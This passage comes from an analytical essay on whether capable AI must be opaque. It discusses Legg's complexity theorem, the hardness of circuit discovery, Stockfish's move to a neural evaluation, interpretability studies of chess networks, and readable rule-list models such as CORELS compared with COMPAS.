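and therefore $K(p) > n - c$. A predictor that can learn everything up to a million bits of complexity must itself be about a million bits long. Letting the predictor give probabilities instead of definite guesses doesn't help, because the sequence can always continue with the bit the predictor considers less likely. The predictor then does no better than chance.

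Legg also showed that a predictor need not be much longer than this. Suppose a designer knew that exactly $h$ of the programs of at most $n$ bits print bits for ever. The predictor could run all the programs side by side, wait until $h$ of them had printed enough bits, pick one that matched the sequence so far, and use its next bit as the prediction. The procedure takes a few lines to write, and nearly all the rest of the predictor's length is $h$, which takes about $n$ bits.

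### Powerful predictors that nobody can verify

Legg's second result applies to any consistent system of axioms rich enough to discuss such programs. Beyond some value of $n$, nobody can prove within that system that a particular program learns every sequence up to complexity $n$, even if it does.

Suppose that such proofs existed for every $n$. A simple program could go through all possible proofs in order until it found one for the chosen $n$, then print the predictor that the proof was about. This program would be short, because apart from a fixed part it contains only the number $n$, and writing down the number one million takes 20 bits. Since the program prints the predictor, it would also be a short description of the predictor. This contradicts the first theorem, which requires the predictor for that $n$ to be about a million bits long. Legg estimates that for reasonable choices of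 axioms and programming language, such proofs become impossible at an $n$ of around 1,000 bits, about as much as 125 characters of ordinary text.

For example, anyone can follow the procedure of the predictor that uses $h$, but for large $n$ nobody could prove that a proposed value of $h$ was the right one. Legg concluded that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. Some people hope to design an AI system and prove things about it, as the replies to Byrnes say Yudkowsky did. Legg's result rules out one very demanding guarantee, that the system will succeed on every sequence up to a bound, but it doesn't rule out proofs of more modest properties.

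### Wyeth's short algorithm that grows into noise

Legg's theorem is one of several arguments in Cole Wyeth's essay *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), which is about the dream of making intelligence safe by writing a beautiful algorithm for it. Wyeth thinks a fairly short algorithm is possible, but it would learn and modify itself, and "eventually it looks like noise".

The example is the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. Byrnes noted that GPT-3's training procedure is fairly simple. But when people compare language models with Solomonoff's ideal predictor, they mean the trained model, which has billions of weights and can pick up new patterns from the text of a conversation without changing them. Wyeth takes Legg's theorem to suggest that we should expect such complexity in anything that can learn so much.

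Wyeth's other argument is about compression. An object compressed as far as possible looks like random bits, because any remaining pattern would allow further compression. Insofar as understanding the world means compressing it, a mind with deep knowledge would look from the outside like noise that a suitable machine can run. Wyeth doubts that starting from a short algorithm would then make the system much safer, or even make it easier to tell what the system is trying to achieve. The link between understanding and compression also underlies surprise accounting, a way of scoring explanations of networks.

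Wyeth calls the essay "intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical justification", and applying the theorem to language models is one of the speculative parts. In Legg's setting, a program that trains a network on the bits so far and uses it to guess the next one is itself a short predictor. The theorem limits what that program can learn, but does not determine how large the network inside it will grow. It would set a minimum size for a finished language model only if the model could learn every sequence up to some high complexity, and nobody has shown that any model can.

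Still, the distinction between the training procedure and the trained model is sound, and it helps explain where the complexity comes from. The training program, the training data and the random starting values are in principle enough to reproduce the weights, so the model's Kolmogorov complexity can't be much more than their combined length. The program is short, and a short program can also generate the starting values, so most of whatever complexity the model has must come from the data. That fits 1a3orn's view that the difficulty lies in what a model has to represent.

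The compression argument is weaker. Engineers routinely round off a network's weights to save memory and lose little performance, so not every bit matters. Data that looks like noise also often does so only because of its format. A compressed novel looks random when opened without the right software, but it is readable once unpacked. Premise 2 is about code that a programmer can follow, which may be much longer than the shortest version.

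### The sequences that require a long predictor

Legg's theorem covers every sequence up to a given complexity, whereas an AI system only has to deal with sequences that occur in the world. Legg describes another predictor, whose program has a small fixed length. After seeing $n$ bits, it runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps each, takes the first one whose output matches the sequence so far, and uses that program's next bit as its prediction. This predictor learns every sequence for which some program eventually needs fewer than $2^n$ steps to reach the $n$th bit. That includes any sequence a real computer could generate at a useful length, so only sequences that are practically impossible to compute require a long predictor.

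So a short predictor could in principle learn the world if the world behaves like a program that runs in reasonable time. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) reach a similar conclusion for classification. They argue that a single general preference for simple explanations is enough for all problems that have some structure. People often infer instead that a designer must build in knowledge of the subject, because other theorists had shown that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems.

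After only 100 bits, Legg's short predictor would need more than $10^{60}$ steps to make its next guess. Practical systems have to answer quickly and learn from limited data, and stored knowledge is one way to do both. Wyeth's essay touches on this through a theorem by the computer scientist Manuel Blum, which shows that for some problems, every program can be replaced by a much faster one. A reader's reply sketches how the faster program can do this by replacing a long calculation with a table of stored answers. Legg notes that the main theorem also holds for measures of complexity that count running time as well as length, so a powerful predictor can't be both short and fast.

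So Sutton may well be right that any usable rule for handling the world is enormously long. If he is, it is because computers and data are limited. Legg's theorem doesn't establish his claim, since it concerns only length.

### Long but readable, short but unpredictable

A long rule can still be transparent. A program that looks up people's numbers in a telephone directory has high Kolmogorov complexity, because there is little pattern in who has which number. But anyone with the directory can predict every answer, so the program is transparent even though it isn't surveyable.

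Legg's short predictor is the opposite case. A programmer can read all of its code and state its rule in a sentence or two, but nobody can use the rule to work out what the predictor will guess after 100 bits. Climate models can also have readable code and unpredictable behaviour.

Kolmogorov complexity also doesn't measure how much a rule's parts depend on one another, and that dependence was the problem with Cyc's statue. A person may be able to find the part that matters for a given question in one program but not in another of the same length.

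### The cost of finding circuits

Finding the relevant part of a neural network may itself take too much computation. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how the computation needed to search for circuits grows with the size of the network. In one of their problems, the task is to find a group of neurons, within a given size limit, that produces the same output as the whole network for a single given input when the other neurons are removed.

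The obvious method is to try every group of neurons. The forum post *how far can observation take us* describes doing this in a network with two layers of three neurons, trained to compute simple logical operations. The spam filter with two layers of 1,000 neurons has $2^{2000}$ possible groups, a number with over 600 digits.

Adolfi and colleagues proved that many versions of the problem are NP-hard. A fast method that worked for every network would therefore also solve a large family of problems, in scheduling and logic among other fields, for which nobody has found a fast general method. Most theorists believe none exists. The problem remains hard for shallow networks, and many versions remain hard even when the circuit only has to be close to the smallest size. Researchers often want the circuit to match the network on more than one input, and requiring a match on all possible inputs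 can make the search harder still.

Less ambitious searches are feasible. Adolfi and colleagues define a quasi-minimal circuit as one that reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron known to be essential, though it may be much larger than the smallest possible circuit. For a single input, a researcher can find one by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes, then putting back the last one, which the circuit can't do without. For the spam filter this takes at most about 2,000 tests.

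NP-hardness also concerns the worst case. If the general belief about NP-hard problems is right, no fast method can handle every possible network, but the networks that training produces might be easier than the hardest ones. Adolfi and colleagues are not especially hopeful about this. They chose worst-case analysis because so little is known about which networks are easy, and they cite experiments in which existing methods disagreed with one another or found circuits that did not behave like the full network. On the other hand, engineers regularly solve large instances of NP-hard problems with methods that are not guaranteed to work every time, and Adolfi and colleagues show that some circuit problems can be translated into a form such methods accept. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents a faster approach. The computation it needs grows roughly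 with the square of the number of places in the network that the researchers examine. If most theorists are right about NP-hard problems, no method this fast is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit in every network.

Ordinary code has even more severe worst-case limits. For example, no method can find the shortest program for every sequence. Programmers can still work with code because they mostly deal with programs that people wrote to be understood. Ordinary training doesn't select networks for being easy to understand, so researchers have less reason to expect that the networks they study will be easy cases.

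## Stockfish: readable chess code replaced by a neural network

The volunteers who develop Stockfish, a free chess engine, have faced the choice that premise 3 describes. Their code for judging positions was readable and strong enough to beat any human player. They replaced it with a neural network, though they would have kept it if the premise described practice.

### How an engine judges a position

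A chess engine combines a search with an evaluation function. The search works through the possible moves, the replies to them, and so on. It can rarely reach the end of the game, so it stops at some point and the evaluation function scores the position. The score is positive if White has the better position and negative if Black does. The engine then works backwards from these scores, assuming that each side picks its best move.

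Suppose White has two possible moves. Black's best reply to the first leads to a score of 0.5 for White. The search then tries one reply to the second move and finds that it leads to −2. It can drop the second move without looking at Black's other replies, because this reply already makes the second move worse for White than the first. Programmers call this shortcut alpha-beta search.

The simplest evaluation function counts material: 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. *Chess* (Cafiero, 2026), a set of course notes, prints Stockfish's old function for the middle of the game, which added terms for mobility (how freely the pieces can move), threats, pawn structure, king safety and several other factors. For most terms, the code calculated White's figure and subtracted Black's.

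In an invented example, White has given up a knight for two pawns, and Black's king has lost its shelter. Later the king reaches safety and nothing else changes.

| Term | King exposed | King safe |
|---|---|---|
| Material | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Mobility | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| King safety | +1.5 | +0.2 |
| Total | +0.8 | −0.5 |

Anyone who reads the table can see why the first position favours White and predict that the advantage will disappear once the king is safe. Stockfish's real numbers were less intuitive. In one version, a knight that attacked none of the squares included in the count lowered its side's middlegame score by 62 units, and a knight that attacked eight of them raised it by 37. The developers found these figures by trial and error, keeping changes that won more games on Fishtest, the project's testing system. So even the readable evaluation came partly from a process like training,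 although people had chosen every term in it.

The readable evaluation also didn't make the whole engine predictable. A person could check the score of any one position, but the engine may search millions of positions before choosing a move, so nobody could work out its choice by hand. Legg's short predictor also has clear code but unpredictable output.

### The network enters and the code leaves

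In August 2020 the project added a second evaluation function, a small network called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". Programmers had introduced the design in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The network's inputs are basic facts about the position, such as where the pieces stand. A typical move changes few of these, so the program only has to update part of the network's sums. The time saved adds up because the search calls the evaluation so often. Stockfish's *introducing nnue evaluation* explains that the developers trained the network on scores for millions of positions, each obtained by searching moderately far ahead. The network therefore learned to estimate the result of such a search without running it.

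Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player 100 points ahead should score about 64%, counting a draw as half a win. In 60,000 fast test games, the version with the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543 against the version with the hand-written evaluation, a lead of about 93 points. The lead was 89 points in 40,000 slower games.

The release notes for Stockfish 12, the first version to include the network, report that against Stockfish 11 it typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost. Doggers put the gain at 130 Elo points in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, though part of this came from retuning the rest of the engine.

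The developers at first kept the old hand-written evaluation for positions where one side was far ahead in material, because it ran faster than the network and a rough score was enough. The wiki article *Stockfish NNUE* credits this arrangement with a gain of 20 points in 2020. By July 2023 the benefit had shrunk to about 2 points, and the developers deleted the old code. In an explanation reproduced in NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation*, they called it "probably the best of its class" but no longer important for the engine's strength. It made up roughly a quarter of Stockfish's code, and they saw little need to keep maintaining it. They had also hoped to get ideas from it for new network inputs or search improvements, but never did.

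Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without the old evaluation code, and a second, smaller network took over the lopsided positions. The release notes report a gain of up to 27 Elo points over the previous version. That gain came from other improvements, since deleting the code had made the engine slightly weaker.

When the hand-written evaluation was deleted, it was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, according to the project's wiki, as quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. With that gap, the engine with the network should score about 81% against the engine with the readable code. Keeping the readable code would therefore have made Stockfish much weaker, although some researchers argue that readable models need not be less accurate, and they may be right about predicting whether defendants will reoffend.

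The readable evaluation's only disadvantage was weaker play against other engines. *PAWN* (2026), a study of how much chess pieces are worth, gives estimated ratings of 2747 for the first Stockfish and 3692 for Stockfish 18. No person has reached 2900. Ratings of engines and people aren't strictly comparable, but an engine 250 points weaker than a current Stockfish would still be far stronger than any human. The old evaluation also had advantages for someone who wanted to learn from the engine. In a forum discussion, *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, one user objected that its terms corresponded to the ideas in traditional strategy books and that the project could at least have kept it as an option.

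### Whether premise 3 survives

Premise 3 does not accurately describe what people do. Stockfish's developers had hand-coded a superhuman rule for judging positions, but they stopped using it when a learned rule won more games. And no one had stopped calling chess engines AI on the grounds that their evaluation was readable.

A defender of the coding argument can reply that the code and the network contain different rules, and that the readable rule was the weaker one. Nobody had a readable version of the network's rule to accept or reject, so the case doesn't show what people would do if they understood what the network had learned. On this view, Stockfish is evidence for premise 1, since experts worked on the hand-written evaluation for more than a decade and still ended up 250 points behind.

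The reply is correct, but it weakens the argument. If people choose an opaque system whenever it performs better, its use doesn't show that a readable system couldn't do the job, since the readable one may only have been somewhat worse. Premise 3 would have to be that people write a rule as code if the code performs as well as the learned version.

Even that may be too strong. Suppose somebody decoded Stockfish's network completely and wrote its rule as a long list of readable conditions. The developers would test the new code against the network, and if it ran more slowly, it would search fewer positions and probably lose. They would then keep using the network even though people understood it. In 2020, the developers kept their existing readable code for lopsided positions because it was faster.

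Stockfish still relies on people's knowledge of chess. Its developers write the search and choose what information the network receives. According to the release notes, Stockfish 18 added inputs for threats between pieces, and Stockfish 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns. Threats and pawn structure were both terms in the old evaluation. People used to decide how much each term was worth, but training now determines that. The release notes for Stockfish 19 describe training on hundreds of billions of positions that another engine's network had scored.

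### Showing the moves without explaining the judgement

In replying, the defender assumes that nobody can turn the network's rule into code. How much of the rule people can recover depends on which part of the engine they examine.

A search is easy to explain. If an engine rejects a capture because it loses the queen three moves later, it can display those moves, and a player can check them on a board. The network scores the position at the end of the line. That score depends on weights adjusted over an enormous number of positions, and there is no similar sequence of steps to display. Similarly, human masters can recite the lines they calculated, but often can't say why a position looked promising.

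A programmer could make an engine produce something that looks like an explanation. Whenever the network evaluated a position as good, the engine could search for a few continuations that turn out well and present those. They might convince a player that the evaluation was right, but they would reveal little about how the network had reached it, because the engine would have picked them afterwards to agree with it.

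### Finding human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, is a better test of whether the judgement itself is readable. It learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games in its training data. Its network takes a position and outputs an expected result and a probability for each move, which then guide a search. If its way of judging positions had been unrelated to anything people know, researchers trying to understand it would have had little to start from.

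In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human concepts in the network's activations. They took many of these concepts from the hand-written evaluation function of Stockfish 8, where programmers had already turned ideas such as king safety and mobility into formulas. They added 116 narrower concepts, such as whether a position contains a fork, in which one piece attacks two others.

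They used probing. For each concept, they calculated its value and recorded the network's activations in up to 100,000 positions from human games. They then fitted a formula, a weighted sum of a limited number of activations, to predict the concept's value, and tested the formula on positions not used for fitting. They repeated this for each layer of the network and at many points in training. For concepts with a numerical value, they measured success by $r^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

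For Stockfish's total score, $r^2$ was above 0.75 from about halfway through the trained network. Formulas based on the activations could also predict whether the opponent threatened checkmate, and were more accurate in later layers, so the network appears to work out some consequences of the opponent's moves without any search. The formulas predicted other concepts poorly, particularly ones concerning pawns, and had almost no success with a few of them in any layer.

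A difference in how the two programs search explains some of the largest errors. In all 12 extreme cases where the formula rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation could ignore such captures because its search always played an exchange through to the end. AlphaZero's search could stop partway through one, so its network had to take them into account.

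The experts who wrote Stockfish's evaluation evidently captured something real about chess, since a program that was not given their knowledge arrived at much of the same assessment. But probing can only find concepts that somebody has already defined, so it recovers the knowledge that resembles the old code and misses the knowledge that makes the network worth using. McGrath and colleagues also caution that their results are correlations. A probe can succeed because the activations contain something that usually accompanies the concept, even if the network does not use the concept to choose moves.

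### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for knowledge in AlphaZero that people lack. They compared the line of play AlphaZero's search selected with lines it rejected, and treated any activation pattern that was stronger throughout the selected line as a candidate concept.

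To test whether a candidate concept was useful, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions exemplifying the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest for being too close to what already appears in human games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. They solved puzzles on their own, studied AlphaZero's lines for the same puzzles, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

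| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four players improved from 25% to 47%. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. With so few players and no comparison group that studied ordinary positions, this is weak evidence that they learned the particular concepts. They may just have realised that the puzzles called for strange moves, although Schut and colleagues think players of this level look for such moves anyway.

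In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further to provoke a pawn advance in front of Black's king, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The resulting weakness beside the king let White give up the queen for a bishop and a knight several moves later and still stand better. Without the pawn advance, the sacrifice would have lost.

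Anyone can follow this once they see the moves, but the concept behind it is harder to define. The method produces no written description, and Schut and colleagues say that their own summaries may not fully capture the concepts. The grandmasters learned from examples, much as the network had. If they did acquire the concept, it was in a form that lets a strong player find a move but would not help a programmer write an evaluation function. This is a problem for premise 2, at least if understanding includes the practical kind that chess players have.

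### What newer studies find inside chess networks

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues tested a 270-million-parameter chess network for six strategic concepts. Their best probes identified the concepts with about 80% to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but typically only 50% to 65% by the fifteenth of 18 layers, compared with 50% for random guessing. They conclude that the network's later stages think in an alien way. That goes too far, because McGrath and colleagues saw similar drops for some concepts in AlphaZero and had more ordinary explanations. A network may use a concept early and then discard it, or store it in a form that a simple probe can't detect.

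Leela Chess Zero, an open project built on AlphaZero's method, has been studied most closely. In 2024 Jenner and colleagues found that its network represents later moves of a winning line when it chooses the first, so it has learned a form of look-ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that a readable account of the network's play built on this finding would give wrong predictions in many positions. They checked which move the network would have made if it had stopped after each of its 15 layers. In thousands of puzzles a middle layer had the winning move, sometimes an immediate checkmate, but the final output was a different move.

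The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, but a preference for safe play that grew stronger in the late layers overrode it. Of the puzzles that the network solved and then lost, 57% involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of those it got right. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the activations to counteract the preference for safety, the network found the winning move in 71.7% of the lost puzzles. Their work helps people predict where the network is likely to make mistakes. But a programmer who had discovered only the look-ahead and written it as code would have produced a program that played differently from the network.

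Lin, Jin and colleagues attempted a fuller account of another Leela network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). They trained simplified substitutes for its layers, in which only a few features are active at a time, and wrote a rule in chess terms for what some of the features detect. A feature for enemy knights matched its rule perfectly. Another feature responds to checkmate threats by the enemy queen. Its rule was right in 67% of the cases where the feature was active, but the feature was active in only 10% of the cases that the rule covered. Lin and colleagues attribute such low coverage to features that divide the cases more finely than the rules do.

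Lin and colleagues also analysed a position in which White could give checkmate at once. The network gave the checkmate a probability of 28.8% and another move 35.8%. They traced this to features that put too much weight on a defensive consideration involving one of White's pawns, and tested the explanation by intervening on those features. The diagnosis is detailed but covers only one position, and they still describe the internal computation of such networks as largely opaque.

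A network's design affects how far this kind of work can get. *Chessformer* (2026) presents an architecture that handles each square of the board separately, so researchers can see both the positions and the squares where a feature is active. Many features corresponded to forks and pins (attacks on a piece that can't move without exposing a more valuable one), and were most active on the squares involved. An evaluation function would also need to specify how thousands of such features combine into a judgement, and none of these studies has produced readable code that plays as the network does.

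## Rule lists for predicting reoffending: learned models that can be read

Researchers can choose a readable form for a rule before training, then have a computer find the best rule of that form. One such form is the rule list, a series of if-then rules in a fixed order, where the first rule that fits a case decides it. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) traces rule lists to a 1987 paper by Ronald Rivest. Research on chess networks instead starts with a trained network and looks for a readable rule inside it.

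### How CORELS learns a rule list

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) presented an algorithm called CORELS in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*. They tried it on the records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, whom the authorities had assessed for risk of reoffending before trial in 2013 and 2014. The task was to predict which of them would face a new criminal charge within two years, and 46% did.

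The algorithm starts from a list of candidate conditions. To make the list, Angelino and colleagues divided columns such as age and number of prior offences into bands, and a program then selected the bands, and pairs of bands, that covered enough people. In most of their work on these data, the list had about 122 conditions, such as "aged 18 to 20 and male".

CORELS then looks for the list $d$ with the lowest value of

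$$R(d) = \ell(d) + \lambda K,$$

where $\ell(d)$ is the share of training cases that the list gets wrong, $K$ is the number of rules, and $\lambda$ is a penalty for each rule. For the Broward data they set $\lambda$ at 0.005. An extra rule was therefore worth adding only if it corrected more than 0.5% of the training cases, or about 31 people.

There are about 1.8 million ways to pick three of 122 conditions and put them in order, and far more for longer lists. CORELS avoids checking them all by building lists from the top down. Since the first matching rule decides a case, later rules can't undo a mistake made by an earlier one. Suppose the best list so far has a score of 0.36, where lower is better, and another list begins with two rules that already get 35.5% of all cases wrong. With the penalty for two rules, its score will be at least 0.365 however it continues, so CORELS can discard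 every list that begins this way. Alpha-beta search similarly drops a chess move after finding one strong reply.

When no possibilities remain, the best list found is provably the best possible from those candidates. In the reported tests, CORELS generally found this list within seconds and finished the proof within about ten minutes. The proof applies only to the training data, so the list still needs testing on other people.

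### Three rules and a default

One of the lists that CORELS learned from the Broward data reads, in words:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict reoffending.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict reoffending.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict reoffending.
4. Otherwise, predict no reoffending.

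The first rule doesn't apply to a woman of 22 with two prior offences, but the second does, so the list predicts that she will reoffend. If she were 24, none of the first three rules would apply, and the list would predict that she won't.

A reader can also find odd results before anyone uses the list. For example, a woman of 19 with three prior offences gets a "no", while a woman of 22 with the same record gets a "yes". So the list is transparent in the coding argument's sense, even though a computer learned it from examples.

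Angelino and colleagues compared CORELS with COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS uses the answers to more than 130 questions to give each person a score from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. They ran CORELS ten times, each time holding back a different tenth of the records for testing. The resulting lists, which closely resembled the one above, were right in 66.5% of cases on average, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS. Results varied by about two percentage points between tests, so the difference means little.

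Neither figure is impressive, since always predicting "no" would be right 54% of the time. But none of the other learning algorithms in the comparison did significantly better than CORELS, including random forests, which combine many decision trees and are hard to read.

The list also makes fairness easier to debate, because people who disagree about whether the rule is fair can see what it is. Both CORELS and COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending more often for black people than for white people. When Angelino and colleagues allowed CORELS to use conditions that mentioned race, its lists never included them. The lists depend on age, sex and prior offences, and the black defendants in the data tended to be younger and have longer records.

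COMPAS is a poor example of a learned black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that experts designed it without standard machine learning, and that its documentation suggests people could read it if the company published it. Its opacity comes from secrecy, the first of Burrell's three sources. The random forests are the more relevant comparison for the coding argument.

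COMPAS is more useful as evidence about the narrower form of premise 3, that people write a rule as code if the code performs as well. A few lines of free code performed as well as the commercial tool, but Rudin, a computer scientist who helped develop CORELS, reported that this had not slowed the justice system's move towards proprietary models. A company can charge for each COMPAS assessment but would find it hard to charge for three rules that anyone can copy.

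### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Many researchers explain a black box by building a second, simpler model of it. Rudin thinks this is a mistake when the stakes are high. If the explanation matched the black box in every case, people could use it instead and wouldn't need the black box. If it matches in only 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a person facing a prison sentence may not know whether their case is one of them.

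An explanation that closely matches a model's outputs may still misdescribe how the model computes them. ProPublica, a news organisation, fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model can predict the scores from race even if COMPAS never uses it. Rudin also criticises heat maps that show which parts of a picture a network relied on. In one example, the map of the evidence for a husky looked almost the same as the map of the evidence for a flute in the same picture.

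Rudin's point about perfect explanations is close to premises 2 and 3, but Rudin concludes that people should train a readable model from the start. In *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), the philosopher Thomas Grote similarly judges readable design the most promising response to opacity in medicine.

These criticisms apply most directly to explanations that imitate a model's outputs. Mechanistic interpretability examines the activations themselves, so it has a better chance of finding the real computation. An incomplete account can still mislead, as with the chess network that found winning moves and then rejected them.

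### Why a simple model may be good enough

Rudin's advice works only if accurate readable models exist. The main argument for expecting them is based on the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose accuracy on a given dataset is close to the best. Because data are limited and noisy, this set may be large and contain models that work very differently. Rudin argues that a large and varied set will probably include a simple model.

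For example, when Angelino and colleagues let CORELS use only age and prior offences from the Broward data, it predicted reoffending for anyone with more than three prior offences, and for anyone under 25 with two or three. This list was also about as accurate as COMPAS. But it predicts that the 19-year-old woman with three prior offences will reoffend and that a 19-year-old man with no record won't, while the earlier list predicts the opposite for both.

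The set is not guaranteed to contain a readable model, and Rudin presents the argument as a theory. *Not being able to say why you see a 2*, a post by Jessica on a statistics blog, describes an easy way to check whether it is likely to contain one. If several very different kinds of model fitted to the data all do about equally well, a simple one probably will too. An analyst who predicts fire risk for individual electricity poles commented on the post that a simple logistic regression did just as well as elaborate combinations of decision trees.

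The best-known test came in 2018, when FICO, an American credit-scoring company, publicly challenged entrants to build a black box that predicted whether borrowers would default, then explain it. Rudin's team saw that the black box was unnecessary, as Rudin and Joanna Radin recount in a 2019 article that Jessica's post discusses. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes what the team submitted instead, an additive model in which each piece of information about a borrower contributes separately to the estimated risk.

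Rudin reports that readable models and black boxes performed equally well on the FICO data, and the entry won the company's recognition prize. The organisers had not asked for a readable model because they did not expect one to be possible. Their expectation is surprising because Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that FICO itself had used logistic regression for credit scores and cited interpretability as a reason.

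### The work done before learning begins

The main objection to treating the rule list as a counterexample is that people determined part of how it generalises when they prepared the data, before any learning took place. Legislators and courts defined what counts as an offence, and clerks recorded the number for each person. Angelino and colleagues replaced ProPublica's three age bands with finer ones for young adults. Without that change, CORELS could not have produced a rule about men aged 18 to 20.

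CORELS added little information. Choosing three conditions in order from 122 takes about 21 bits, and the predictions attached to them take a few more. By comparison, the larger spam filter from the start of this report has eleven million weights.

Rudin limits the claim about accuracy to data whose columns already mean something. An image consists of thousands of colour values, and a rule such as "if pixel 2,041 is dark" would not help anyone understand how it was classified. For images, Rudin proposes networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. Such a network might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of clay-coloured sparrows in the training pictures. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are built from.

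The comparisons are part of the network's calculation, so they are more than an explanation added afterwards. But the network also learns its own measure of resemblance, so a person can see which two heads it matched but not necessarily what it treated as similar about them. Nobody has produced anything like a short rule list for raw images or open text.

### Readable kinds of model that nobody can read

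Lipton objects to calling whole families of models readable. On his strictest definition, a model is transparent if a person can take an input and work through every step to the prediction in a reasonable time. A person can do this for a linear model, which computes a weighted sum, if it has five inputs but not if it has thousands. Lipton concludes that a long rule list or a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a small neural network.

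Angelino and colleagues discuss a regression model that other researchers built from New York police records to predict whether a person stopped and searched would have a weapon. The full model had 7,705 variables. The researchers reduced these to 98 and then to three, which an officer could use by adding 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for a suspicious bulge, and 1 for sights or sounds of criminal activity. All three versions are linear, but only the last is easy to work out in one's head.

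A single weight in a large linear model may not help either, because its meaning depends on the model's other inputs. In Lipton's example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age or weak immunity. He adds that linear models often need heavily processed inputs to perform as well as neural networks, and the processing can make the inputs hard to understand.

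This doesn't affect the three-rule list, which passes Lipton's strictest test. It does mean that readable models may not stay readable on harder tasks.

### Whether a rule list counts as AI

A defender of the coding argument may reply that the Broward list is statistics, not AI. If the only reason for not counting it as AI is that people can read it, then the claim that AI is opaque is true only by definition.

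That definition would be awkward because it would class CORELS as statistics at one setting and AI at another. On another set of New York police records, a penalty of 0.04 per rule gave lists of two rules, while a penalty of 0.0025 gave lists of six to ten. With enough candidate conditions and a tiny penalty, the same program could produce a list too long for anyone to follow.

A defender could instead say that predicting reoffending is too simple to require intelligence. This gives the claim some content, although judges make the same kind of prediction and are thought to use intelligence to do it. The claim would then be that systems for seeing or conversing must be opaque, and the Broward list is not evidence against that. But the defender would need to explain why those tasks are different, and the three premises don't explain it because they don't distinguish hard tasks from easy ones.

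Finding a good rule by hand is hard. Rudin mentions a collaborator who spent months trying to build a medical scoring system by adding and removing variables before an algorithm helped. This difficulty is a reply to the defender if they also doubt that premise 1 applies because the finished list looks like something a person could have written.

### Readable models against the best of 2026

In slides published by the Philadelphia Fed, Rudin said that most learning methods, including simple ones, are equally accurate on tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns. Recent results contradict this as a general claim. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, compared models on 51 datasets selected from 1,053 and rated them on the Elo scale. A lead of 400 points means that a model should do better about 91% of the time. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, print the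 leaderboard as it stood in autumn 2026, which includes these entries:

| Model | Type | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | large pretrained network | 1,957 |
| LightGBM | many decision trees added together | 1,410 |
| Explainable Boosting Machine | additive, designed to be readable | 1,254 |
| Random forest, default settings | many decision trees averaged | 1,000 |
| Linear model | weighted sum | 988 |

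The Explainable Boosting Machine learns a viewable curve for each column and adds up the results. It beats even well-tuned random forests, but LightGBM should do better than it on about 71% of datasets, and Kumo-Tabular on about 98%. Kumo-Tabular and its closest rivals are foundation models, networks that train on huge numbers of other tables and then make predictions for a new one without further training. These models are still improving, and according to *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a newer version of one rival had reached a score of 1,998 by November.

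Elo ratings show how often a model wins, but not by how much. *TabTune* (2025) puts the typical advantage of foundation models over combined decision trees at 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy. That difference could matter much more to a bank with millions of customers than to a judge who has to give reasons.

Rudin objects that such rankings compare models on fixed data. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. Being able to read the models helped the team find and correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions by much more than that. A leaderboard can't measure that benefit, but it also gives no reason to think the benefit would usually make up for the gap.

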